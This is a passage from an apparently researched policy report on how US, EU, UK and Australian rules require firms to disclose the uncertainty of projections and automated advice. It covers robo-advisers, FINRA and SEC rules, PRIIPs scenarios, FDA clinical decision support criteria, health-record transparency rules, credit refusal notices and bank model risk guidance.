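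According to Gayed's account of the order, the SEC answered such criticism by saying that the general standards and the duty to keep records together require firms to substantiate their figures. That is probably true in extreme cases but less convincing in ordinary ones, because the express duties in the February text would have changed what FINRA had to prove. Under that text, a firm that could not produce written support for its 8% projection would have broken the rule for that reason alone. Under the final text, the firm needs a record of where the 8% came from, and an examiner who doubts it has to argue that the communication was misleading or the forecast unwarranted.

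#### Who may see the projections

NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators, told the SEC that it could not support the proposal without stronger protections, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*. It wanted firms to have procedures to ensure that retail investors who receive projections have the expertise to understand them. It also wanted firms to give retail investors projections only as part of a recommendation, when a broker must act in the customer's best interest.

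FINRA replied that it intends projections to go only to investors who have the expertise and resources to analyse them, and that brokers generally could not include them in material for a mass retail audience. But the text of the amendment instead requires procedures to ensure that a projection is "relevant to the likely financial situation and investment objectives" of its audience. For a retired teacher with $800,000 in savings who wants a steady income, a private loan fund with a 9% target is relevant to her finances and goals, whether or not she can judge if 9% is plausible. FINRA also confirmed that the amendment does not limit projections to institutions. NASAA's objection therefore seems sound, and much will depend on how FINRA's examiners treat firms that define their audience generously.

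Neither the February text nor the final one requires a firm to report how its earlier projections turned out. The Money Management Institute, a trade group, came closest to raising the matter when it asked FINRA for a checklist of what brokers should find out about another firm's model, including its historical accuracy. FINRA declined, writing that the necessary checks would depend on the circumstances.

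The retirement planner remains under Rule 2214, which requires a fixed warning. From February, a broker's customers may therefore read that the planner's 72% figure is hypothetical and not a guarantee, while the broker can use its own words to explain the risks in a brochure that gives a fund's 9% target.

### Investment advisers and the Titan case

Most robo-advisers in the United States are registered investment advisers, and the SEC's Marketing Rule governs their advertising. The SEC adopted the rule in December 2020, and advisers had to comply from November 2022. It classifies projections, target returns and back-tests as "hypothetical performance".

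Under the Marketing Rule, an adviser may advertise hypothetical performance if it has procedures to ensure that the figures are relevant to the intended audience's likely finances and goals, and gives that audience enough information to understand the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. FINRA's new exception closely follows these conditions. The adviser need not know each reader's circumstances and may group investors into types. The rule also generally requires an adviser that shows returns before fees to show returns after fees just as prominently.

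Under the Marketing Rule, an adviser's interactive planning tool is exempt from the conditions on hypothetical performance if the adviser describes the method and its limitations, explains that results may vary, describes how the tool selects investments, and discloses that the outcomes are hypothetical. The SEC borrowed these four disclosures from FINRA Rule 2214 but lets advisers write their own warning. A robo-adviser's retirement planner thus faces nearly the same requirements as a broker's, and neither set covers calibration.

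In August 2023 the SEC brought its first case under the Marketing Rule, against Titan Global Capital Management, a New York adviser that offered its strategies through an app. Titan had advertised "annualized" results of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy without making clear that the figure assumed the strategy's first three weeks of returns would continue for a whole year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to about 2,700% over 52 weeks. The SEC also found that Titan lacked the required procedures on audience, and it raised several matters unrelated to performance. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings, gave up about $192,000 and paid a penalty of $850,000.

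The Titan case partly supports FINRA's claim that general standards are enough, because the SEC could call the advertisement misleading without a specific rule against extrapolating from three weeks. But few cases are that clear. If a firm advertises a projection of 8% when the evidence better supports 6%, no single omission makes the figure absurd, and the firm can point to a reputable forecast that matches it.

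In later cases the SEC has concentrated on procedure. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports that the SEC fined five advisers in 2024 for advertising hypothetical performance without the required policies on its intended audience. Such a violation is easy to prove because the SEC only has to show that the adviser lacked the policies, not that the figures were wrong. Almazora also reports that disclosures that satisfy the Marketing Rule will not automatically satisfy FINRA's rule, so a firm registered as both a broker and an adviser has to check its material against both.

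### The European Union's required scenarios

Unlike FINRA, which bans forecasts, the European Union requires them. Since 2018, the PRIIPs Regulation has required anyone who sells a packaged investment product to retail investors to provide a short key information document. The regulation covers structured products, insurance policies with an investment element and, since 2023, most retail funds. The document shows what an investor might get back, after the product's costs, in favourable, moderate, unfavourable and stress scenarios. The law fixes the calculation, so two firms with the same product should arrive at the same figures.

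The original method for most funds used the previous five years of returns. It estimated their average and their spread, projected both over the recommended holding period, and reported the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. Leaving out some corrections for lopsided or extreme returns, the total log return over N years was roughly

N × m + z × s × √N

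where m is the average yearly log return, s is its standard deviation, and z is −1.28, 0 or 1.28 for the three scenarios.

Suppose a fund has just had five good years, with m at 12% and s at 15%. For €10,000 held for five more years, the formula gives about €18,200 in the moderate scenario and €27,990 in the favourable one. Even in the unfavourable scenario, the investor gets €11,860, a gain of almost 19%. If the fund had instead lost 1% a year, the moderate scenario would show a loss. The documents therefore showed the highest returns after a long rise in the market, when people are most tempted to buy.

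The scenarios mistakenly treated a five-year average return as if it were known exactly. When annual returns have a standard deviation of 15%, five years of data leave the average uncertain by 15/√5, or 6.7 percentage points a year. The scenarios accounted for random variation in future returns but not for this uncertainty in the average, although the two are equally large over five years. In January 2018, weeks after the rules took effect, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned that the scenarios for a minority of products might be too optimistic and mislead consumers.

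Revising the method took years, partly because the board of the EU's insurance supervisor did not approve a first draft in 2020. The new rules have applied since January 2023. For most funds, the firm now looks back over ten years, or longer if the recommended holding period exceeds five years, and calculates the result for every holding period of the recommended length. The worst result becomes the unfavourable scenario, the median becomes the moderate one and the best becomes the favourable one. If the fund's history is too short, the firm uses a benchmark for the missing years. The document also carries a fixed warning that markets "could develop very differently in the future".

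The revision corrects the worst fault, since one good five-year stretch no longer determines every scenario. But it shares a weakness with back-tests of retirement planners. Ten years of data contain about 60 five-year periods with monthly starts, but at most two that do not overlap. If the decade had no crash, the unfavourable scenario will still be mild.

The change also made the figures harder to check. Under the old method, about one product in ten should have ended below its unfavourable scenario, so a supervisor could in principle have measured the forecasts' calibration against results. The new scenario uses the worst period in the last ten years, with no estimate of how likely a worse one is.

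### What the United Kingdom put in their place

The UK inherited the PRIIPs rules when it left the EU, but decided that no formula for projecting returns was good enough. From January 2023 the FCA required firms to replace the numerical scenarios with a written explanation of what could raise or lower an investor's return and what might happen in severely adverse conditions. This avoids false precision, but a reader told that higher interest rates could reduce a bond fund's value still doesn't know whether the loss might be 3% or 30%.

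The FCA has since written a new regime for consumer composite investments, which replaces the PRIIPs document. The final rules date from December 2025. Firms have been able to use them since April 2026 and must switch by June 2027. Their product summaries will generally include a graph of up to ten years of past performance, and no forecast. The graph cannot be miscalibrated because it makes no prediction, but investors may well treat it as a prediction.

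FINRA still bans showing projected returns to the general public, with exceptions for calculators and planning tools. Savers in the UK or the United States who want to know what a particular fund may be worth in ten years will mostly have to work it out themselves. In the EU, savers get an estimate from a set formula, though its first version was badly flawed.

### What a robo-adviser must explain about its algorithm

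A robo-adviser that shows no projected return may still give wrong advice, for example by putting too much of a nervous customer's money into shares. Regulators have dealt with this mostly by asking firms to describe how the service works.

The main US document is a guidance update on robo-advisers that SEC staff published in February 2017. It explains how advisers can meet their existing duties and has no legal force of its own. The staff suggested that firms state that an algorithm manages the account and describe what it does, such as choosing and rebalancing a portfolio, along with its assumptions and limitations. If the algorithm relies on modern portfolio theory, which builds portfolios from estimates of each asset's return, risk and correlation with the others, the staff suggested that firms explain that theory's limitations too. They also suggested disclosing particular risks, for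 example that the algorithm may rebalance without regard to market conditions, and explaining when the firm's employees might override it, what role any outside company played in developing it, and how much people are involved.

Much of the guidance concerns bad input data. A robo-adviser may have no information about a customer beyond her answers to a short questionnaire. The staff suggested that firms explain how they use those answers, and consider whether the questions are clear and whether the software catches contradictions. A customer who says she wants maximum growth but cannot accept any loss might see a pop-up prompting her to reconsider. This case-level statement would reach her before the recommendation, while she can still correct her answers.

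The staff recommended that firms test and back-test their algorithm's code and monitor its performance once it is in use. They treated this as a matter of internal compliance, so firms must tell customers that the algorithm has limitations but need not share any evidence of how much those limitations matter.

A description of an algorithm is also of little use if the algorithm doesn't do what the firm describes. In December 2018 the SEC settled with Wealthfront, a large robo-adviser that sold losing investments to reduce its customers' taxes. Under US tax law, a customer loses this benefit if the account buys the same investment again within 30 days, which is known as a wash sale. Wealthfront had told customers it would monitor their accounts for wash sales but did not, and they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the strategy. The firm paid a $250,000 penalty. The SEC could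 establish the error from trading records, which is much easier than showing that a portfolio was too risky for its owner. In 2021, SEC examiners reported on a wider set of firms offering automated advice, nearly all of which had received a letter listing deficiencies.

#### The EU and Australia

In the EU, investment firms must assess whether their advice suits the client, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how in its suitability guidelines. The current version has applied since October 2023 and includes passages on robo-advice. Firms should tell clients how far humans are involved and how to reach one. They should also explain that the client's answers directly affect the recommendation, and say whether the firm uses any other information about the client. ESMA suggests putting the most important points in pop-up boxes. It also wants firms to test whether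 their client questionnaire is clear and to check the answers for inconsistencies.

ESMA expects firms to document the algorithm's purpose and design, keep a written test plan with results, control changes, and have a way to suspend the service when an error appears. As in the United States, these records stay with the firm and its supervisor.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission published similar guidance in 2016 as Regulatory Guide 255. A firm that gives digital advice should have someone who understands the algorithm's rationale and risks. It should also test the algorithm regularly and be able to stop the advice if it finds a fault. Before the client starts, the firm should explain what the advice covers and what it leaves out, because a tool may, for instance, recommend a share portfolio to someone who would do better to pay off a credit card. The guide also expects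 firms to filter out people for whom the tool is unsuitable.

Australian law adds a duty that neither of the others states so directly. If it is reasonably apparent that personal advice rests on incomplete or inaccurate information about the client, the adviser must warn the client and suggest they consider whether the advice is appropriate. The warning is specific to the client's case, but it covers only doubt about the client's data, not uncertainty in the return forecasts behind the portfolio.

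### The withdrawn US proposal and AI-generated advice

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive data analytics, meaning software that firms use to predict or influence investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to find out whether its technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, for example by prompting her to trade more often, and if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough, which was among the industry's main objections. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. The withdrawal did not change the rules on uncertainty, since a firm could have met the proposal's requirements with a tool that was free of conflicts but made wildly overconfident forecasts.

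In Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA asked for comments on modernising Rule 2210, its communications rule. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. According to GRIP, a compliance news service, FINRA's proposals that summer covered AI-generated content, projections and social media posts.

FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply regardless of technology and cover what a language model writes on a firm's behalf. A brokerage whose chatbot writes that a customer will probably earn 8% a year has projected performance and needs an exception. The exception for planning tools may not help, because Rule 2214 defines such a tool as one that produces simulations and statistical analyses. A chatbot that ran the planner and reported its 72% result with the four disclosures could plausibly qualify, but one that generated "about 70%" as text would not have run a simulation to get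 that number.

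## Clinical decision support: what the clinician must be told

Under US law, developers of medical software can avoid a stricter rule by disclosing enough, much as makers of planning tools can under FINRA's exception. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. But software isn't a device if it lets clinicians check its recommendations for themselves and meets three other conditions.

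### The four criteria

Congress set four conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and software must meet all of them to fall outside the definition of a device.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and laboratory results or a clinical guideline.
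3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data the software uses. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device no matter what its maker discloses. Software for patients fails criterion 3.

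Only Criterion 4 concerns what the user learns. It requires the developer to intend the software to let clinicians review its reasoning, but it doesn't require that clinicians actually do so. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how to meet the criterion. The guidance is not binding, but a developer that departs from it risks having the agency treat its software as an unauthorised device.

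### What the FDA recommends under Criterion 4

The FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should list the inputs it needs and explain how to obtain them and what quality the data must have. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients studied resembled their own. Each output should come with relevant facts about the patient and what the FDA calls "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

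One of the FDA's examples is software for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes walking harder over time. The software uses a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up options such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test.

| The FDA's recommendation | What the COPD software provides |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, the clinicians and patients it is for, and a use that is not urgent |
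| Inputs | Age, average daily steps, the date of the measurement, and how the software collects the data |
| Development and validation | A plain-language summary of how the algorithm uses age and steps, and of any validation studies |
| Patient-specific information | The patient's averages over time beside those of similar patients, the number of days with no step data, and a note if the daily counts vary a lot |

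Suppose the software reports that a patient walked an average of 3,200 steps a day over the past month, and notes that 9 of the 30 days have no reading. If she forgot to wear the tracker on nine ordinary days, 3,200 is still a fair estimate. If she left it off because she was too breathless to get out of bed, and walked only about 500 steps on each of those days, her true average was about 2,400. The software can't distinguish these cases from the step data, but the clinician can ask her why the readings are missing.

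The note about variability helps in a similar way. If the counts on the other 21 days typically differ from their average by 1,800 steps, the average is uncertain by about 1,800/√21, or 390 steps, so a drop of 300 steps since the previous month could easily be due to chance.

The FDA's recommendations do not include a numerical measure of confidence. The COPD software need not estimate how likely it is that the patient's disease is getting worse, or report how often clinicians who followed similar suggestions found a problem. The note about missing days and the validation summary help, but neither gives the clinician a number for how much to trust this suggestion.

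The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance gave developers a reason to avoid showing probabilities, because it treated a risk score for a specific disease as an output that could make software a medical device. The FDA dropped that passage in 2026, so developers are freer to show probabilities, though the FDA still doesn't ask them to.

Another of the FDA's examples shows how much detail the agency expects. It describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm that its developers trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software fails Criterion 4 despite this large training set and labelling that describes its purpose and summarises its performance. The clinician can't see which facts the software took from the patient's record or which of them most influenced the recommendation. She also can't tell whether the developers tested the algorithm on separate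 data, or how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density.

The other example, software that ranks cancer drugs by clinical study results, passes. It gives the clinician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match her patient, and briefly summarises the strength of each, including the number of patients and whether treatments were randomly assigned. This is the closest the FDA comes to recommending a statement of confidence, but that confidence concerns the published evidence, not the software's ranking.

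### Whether a clinician can check a complex model

Criterion 4 works best when software applies published rules. If a program matches a patient with kidney failure to a treatment guideline, the clinician can open the guideline and check the match. The objection to the criterion is that she cannot make a comparable check on a model that combines, say, 200 variables from the hospital record. She can learn from a plain-language description who was in the training data, how well the model did in a validation study and which variables mattered most for this patient, but not whether the model weighed those variables correctly.

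Plain-language summaries of how the different versions of QRISK performed would have read much alike. A clinician who had read one carefully would have had no reason to doubt her patient's estimate, even if another version put the patient on the other side of the treatment threshold.

The FDA lets developers use an alternative approach as long as it enables independent review, and in some cases they may need usability testing to find out whether it does. For example, a developer might show the clinician the most similar past patients and their outcomes. A good usability test would give clinicians a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and measure whether the explanations help them find the errors.

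This answers part of the objection, because a developer can't assume that a written description is enough. But the FDA sets no pass mark for usability testing, and a developer that concludes its software is not a device generally doesn't have to submit anything to the agency. The developer therefore decides whether to run the test and what counts as success, even though it has the most to gain from passing. The FDA also wants developers to put the most relevant facts first to avoid information overload, which is sensible but makes it harder to explain a complicated model fully.

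### Single recommendations

The FDA reads Criterion 3 as covering software that offers options, such as a list of possible diagnoses, but not software that gives one specific answer or directive. If this reading were applied strictly, many simple calculators would count as medical devices.

In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for an FDA webinar (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), includes in this category software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. PREVENT, which gives a doctor one ten-year risk, seems to fit this description. The policy would not cover such software if it also used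 genetic data without an established link to the prediction, or if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

Criterion 4 still applies, so developers who rely on this policy must disclose as much as before. The policy is a decision not to enforce the law, so the FDA can reverse it without an act of Congress.

In another of the FDA's examples, software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The agency doesn't set a percentage for this or recommend showing the clinician how improbable the alternatives are. The software's calibration therefore matters a great deal. An overconfident model like tool C, which always reports 98% confidence, would show a single diagnosis every time, including the one case in five where the diagnosis is wrong. If another model shows only pneumonia, the clinician can't tell whether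 it put the probability of a lung clot at 1% or 10%, and she might well order a scan at 10%.

### Urgent decisions

Software that supports an urgent decision fails Criterion 4 however much it discloses, because the FDA thinks the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the disclosure. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. So is software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist hospital. Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA used to consider urgency under Criterion 3 as well but now considers it only under Criterion 4.

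The agency bases its reasoning on automation bias and also considers how far the software automates the decision. On the bias, it cites a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. Researchers have since tested clinicians directly, and their results are a better guide to how well disclosure works in a hospital.

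Excluding urgent uses makes sense, since a disclosure that nobody has time to read can't protect a patient. But the FDA's test gives little guidance on software for slower decisions. A doctor who has a week to choose a treatment can read everything the developer wrote and still be unable to check a model with 200 variables.

### Software that is a device

If software is a device, the FDA can examine the evidence itself, and the developer informs clinicians through the labelling, which includes the instructions for use. US law requires labelling to give adequate directions and not to mislead. In January 2025, the FDA proposed more specific advice in draft guidance on devices that use AI.

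Under the FDA's draft, developers would test the model on data they had not used to train it and report its performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients. Labelling would state that the device uses AI and explain its inputs, its outputs and how much of the task it automates. It would also describe the data used to develop the model and the model's performance and known limitations. The draft includes a sample model card, a short standard summary of this information.

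Confidence intervals matter most for small groups. Suppose a device finds 180 of 200 cancers in a validation study. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 93%. If only 20 of those cancers were in women under 40 and the device found 18, its sensitivity in that group is also 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Labelling that gave only the two percentages would suggest that the device was as well tested in women under 40 as in the whole study.

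A clinician still has to turn these averages into a judgement about her patient. If a device detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it, the chance that a patient it flags is ill depends on how common the disease is. That chance is 69% in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only 32% where 5% have it. Labelling can help by giving these figures for realistic settings, because few clinicians will work them out during an appointment.

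The document was still a draft at the start of 2026, and the FDA had planned to finalise it in the fiscal year ending that September. Even the final guidance would be a recommendation, although a developer that ignores it can expect questions when seeking FDA authorisation for its device.

### The disclosure rule for health records, and its repeal

Another federal rule, known as HTI-1, has covered predictive tools whether or not they are medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued it in December 2023. ONC certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on this certification to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. HHS (2023) described the rule's transparency requirements for algorithms as the first of their kind.

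Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission to hospital, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, they include:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
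- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how its developers validated it and how well it performs
- how they will maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. HTI-1 covered some information that the FDA does not ask for under Criterion 4, such as the source of funding and the plan for updates. A notable gap was that developers without results from outside validation could state that the information was not available. Like most labelling, the source attributes described the system as a whole, so a doctor couldn't use them to judge how likely it was that a particular sepsis alert was right.

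ONC has decided to repeal these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cutting the source attributes and related risk management from a criterion it would keep. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria but still cuts the source attributes and risk management requirements, which end on 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that developers will also no longer face federal certification audits of how they watch for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practice change.

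Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters argued that the information was really for the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety.

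The commenters have the better argument. Doctors don't read a validation summary on a night shift, which is a good reason not to show it to them, but a hospital may still need it before buying the tool. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital with its own AI committee will probably manage this, but a small one may not know what to ask for or have the bargaining power to get it. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure doesn't show what the source attributes cost.

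Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the loss when it concludes that the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's device review. Criterion 4 still gives the maker of a treatment-recommendation tool a reason to describe its validation, since that is part of how the tool avoids being classified as a device. But software that only supports a hospital's administration is exempt from device law without disclosing anything. The anti-discrimination rule doesn't fill that gap, because it directs health care providers to look for tools that use characteristics such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination, not to find out how accurate a tool is.

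### Device rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has no equivalent of Criterion 4, so a developer cannot avoid device regulation by explaining its software well. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. By contrast, the FDA lists alerts for drug interactions and allergies among the software functions that are not necessarily devices.

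The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in a class that an independent body must assess before sale, although some older products have until the end of 2028 to comply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including how it classifies software. The EU AI Act may add duties for devices that use AI.

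The regulation requires diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function to be accurate enough for their purpose. The manufacturer must state the "limits of accuracy" and describe the device's performance and any remaining risks in the instructions.

Stating limits of accuracy makes sense for a thermometer, because a nurse who knows it is accurate to within 0.1 degrees knows roughly how far off any single reading may be. Diagnostic software has no such margin, so its manufacturer usually reports sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), which are averages over many patients. The same legal phrase therefore gives the nurse a case-level statement about a temperature but the radiologist only a system-level statement about a suspected tumour.

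Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented older EU directives. These regulations also require manufacturers to state limits of accuracy, but only for devices with a measuring function, not for diagnostic devices in general. A program that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease arguably does not measure anything in the way a blood pressure monitor does, so its maker may not have to make this disclosure. The general duties to describe performance and risks would still apply.

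Much medical software in Great Britain is also in the lowest risk class, so its manufacturers can declare their own compliance. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has long planned to move some of it into higher classes. In 2024 the agency, the FDA and Health Canada published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning, but these are not binding.

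## Credit tools: what applicants, lenders and supervisors are told

Clinicians receive clinical software's disclosures before they make a decision, but loan applicants usually hear nothing until the lender has decided. US law then requires the lender to give reasons for a refusal, but not to disclose how uncertain its estimate was.

### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender must generally reply within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must contain either the specific reasons for the refusal or a statement that the applicant has a right to them if she asks within 60 days.

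Under Regulation B, a lender can't give "you did not score enough points" as its only reason for denying credit. A lender using the CFPB's sample letter, which contains a similar sentence, must also list the reasons the applicant's score was low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of employment" without adding that it was too short.

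Telling rejected applicants the reasons for the decision makes discrimination easier to detect and helps them correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. Neither purpose strictly depends on disclosing a probability, which may be why the law has never required it.

Under Regulation B, a lender that receives an incomplete application may write to the applicant, list the information it still needs and set a deadline. This notice is the only uncertainty disclosure in the process that reaches the applicant in time to change the result.

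### The score and its range

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second set of disclosures. Since July 2011, a lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant has had to disclose the score, its date, the range of possible scores, the company that supplied the score and up to four factors that lowered it. The list can include a fifth factor if the applicant had made many recent applications for credit.

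The range shown to applicants with their credit score gives the lowest and highest possible scores, 300 and 850 for the best-known US scores. It is not a margin of error, so an applicant who scores 668 sees the same range as one who scores 810.

Some lenders give applicants a notice that compares their credit score with other people's, in a chart or a sentence. Lenders can use this notice to avoid sending separate ones to customers who get worse terms. An applicant might learn from it that she scored higher than 35% of consumers, but not how many people with her score fail to repay.

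The factors that lowered a credit score may differ from the reasons a lender refused a loan, so neither list can replace the other. The CFPB made this point in its commentary and repeated it in a 2023 circular.

### A refusal by three points

Suppose a bank scores applicants on four items and lends to anyone with at least 200 points. At 200 points the estimated chance of default is 5%, or 19 people who repay for each one who doesn't, and every 20 extra points double those odds. An applicant with 197 points has odds of about 17 to 1, or a 5.5% chance of default. The bank expects 11 defaults among 200 people with her score, compared with 10 among 200 people who score 200.

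A bank can choose which reasons to give a rejected applicant by using a method from the CFPB's commentary, which compares the applicant's points on each item with the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Item | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score from an outside agency (hers is 668) | 92 | 88 | +4 |
| Debt payments relative to income | 41 | 50 | −9 |
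| Time in current job | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| Time as a customer of the bank | 40 | 34 | +6 |
| Total | 197 | 202 | −5 |

The applicant's notice would give debt payments and time in her current job as the reasons. Because the outside credit score counted toward the bank's total, she would also receive that score, its range of 300 to 850 and the factors that lowered it. The bank generally doesn't have to disclose its own total, so the only score in the letter would be her credit score, on which she did better than most people who barely passed.

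She wouldn't learn that the cut-off was 200, that she missed it by three points, or that the 5.5% risk estimate is uncertain. If doubt about the model's weights gives that estimate a 95% interval from 4.1% to 7.4%, the corresponding range for her total is 188 to 206, and there is about one chance in four that her real risk is below the bank's 5% limit. An applicant whom the bank accepted with 201 points has nearly the same interval.

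There are reasonable arguments for not telling applicants how uncertain their risk estimates are. A cut-off has to fall somewhere, and a bank that refuses an applicant with an estimated risk of 5.5% when its limit is 5% has followed its best estimate. Lenders also worry that applicants who know the cut-off will adjust their answers to reach it. And an applicant can't choose to rely less on the estimate, as a doctor can, because the bank has already acted on it.

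A rejected applicant still has to decide what to do next. If she narrowly missed the cutoff, another lender with a slightly different model may well accept her. If she missed by 60 points, she should probably pay down her debts first. If she guesses wrong and applies too soon, the application can leave an enquiry on her credit file that lowers her score a little.

### Refusals by complex models

With a points table, anyone can check the reasons for a credit decision by subtraction. That doesn't work for a machine-learning model in which hundreds of variables interact, so lenders use a second method to estimate how much each variable contributed. The results can depend on which method they use. If a model raises its risk estimate only when high debts and a new job occur together, one method may attribute the increase to the debts, another to the job, and a third may divide it between them.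 The reason in the letter is then an estimate, and the applicant isn't told how reliable it is.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons however complex its algorithm, and that a lender using an approximate explanation method must be able to check that its explanations are accurate. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on the sample form when the real reason was something else. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

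The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The bureau now issues guidance only where it is necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance, according to Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*. The circulars interpreted Regulation B and did not create new duties, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that a lender must test its explanations, which applicants have no practical way to do themselves.

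### What supervisors ask of banks' models

Bank supervisors have paid much more attention than consumer regulators to how wrong a model may be. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its main text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommended that banks consider reporting a range of outputs to "avoid spurious precision". It also distinguished models that forecast values, which need accuracy, from models that rank risks, which need to separate good cases from bad. These two requirements correspond roughly to calibration and resolution.

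The guidance also allowed banks to handle uncertainty by adjusting a model's output to be more conservative. This can make sense for the bank, but it can also lead the bank to refuse applicants it would otherwise accept. If a bank adds half a percentage point to every estimate because it doubts its model, an applicant's estimated risk might rise from 4.8% to 5.3%, putting her over the bank's limit. Her notice would still list her debts and her job as the reasons for refusal, even though she lost the loan because of the bank's uncertainty.

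According to another passage, a bank's own staff tend not to challenge results that favour them, and wrongly refused applicants never show up in the bank's losses.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the core advice on testing models and having independent experts challenge them, but several things changed:

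| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Showing a range of outputs | Described as a useful way to signal uncertainty | Not mentioned |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the model's importance and other conditions warrant |
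| Failure to follow the guidance | Banks "should" follow it | Will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The annual review comes from the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Supervisors can still act under SR 26-2 if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The Federal Reserve says the model risk guidance excludes generative AI because such models are new and changing fast, and the Fed leaves banks to choose suitable controls. A bank that used a language model to read applicants' bank statements would therefore have no model risk guidance written for that use, though it would still have to send accurate reasons under Regulation B. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The three agencies plan to ask for public comment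 on model risk management, including banks' use of AI.

Dropping the advice on ranges was a small change, since the old version only described them as useful, but it removed the clearest recommendation in US bank guidance that people reading a model's output should see how uncertain it is.

### Automated home valuations

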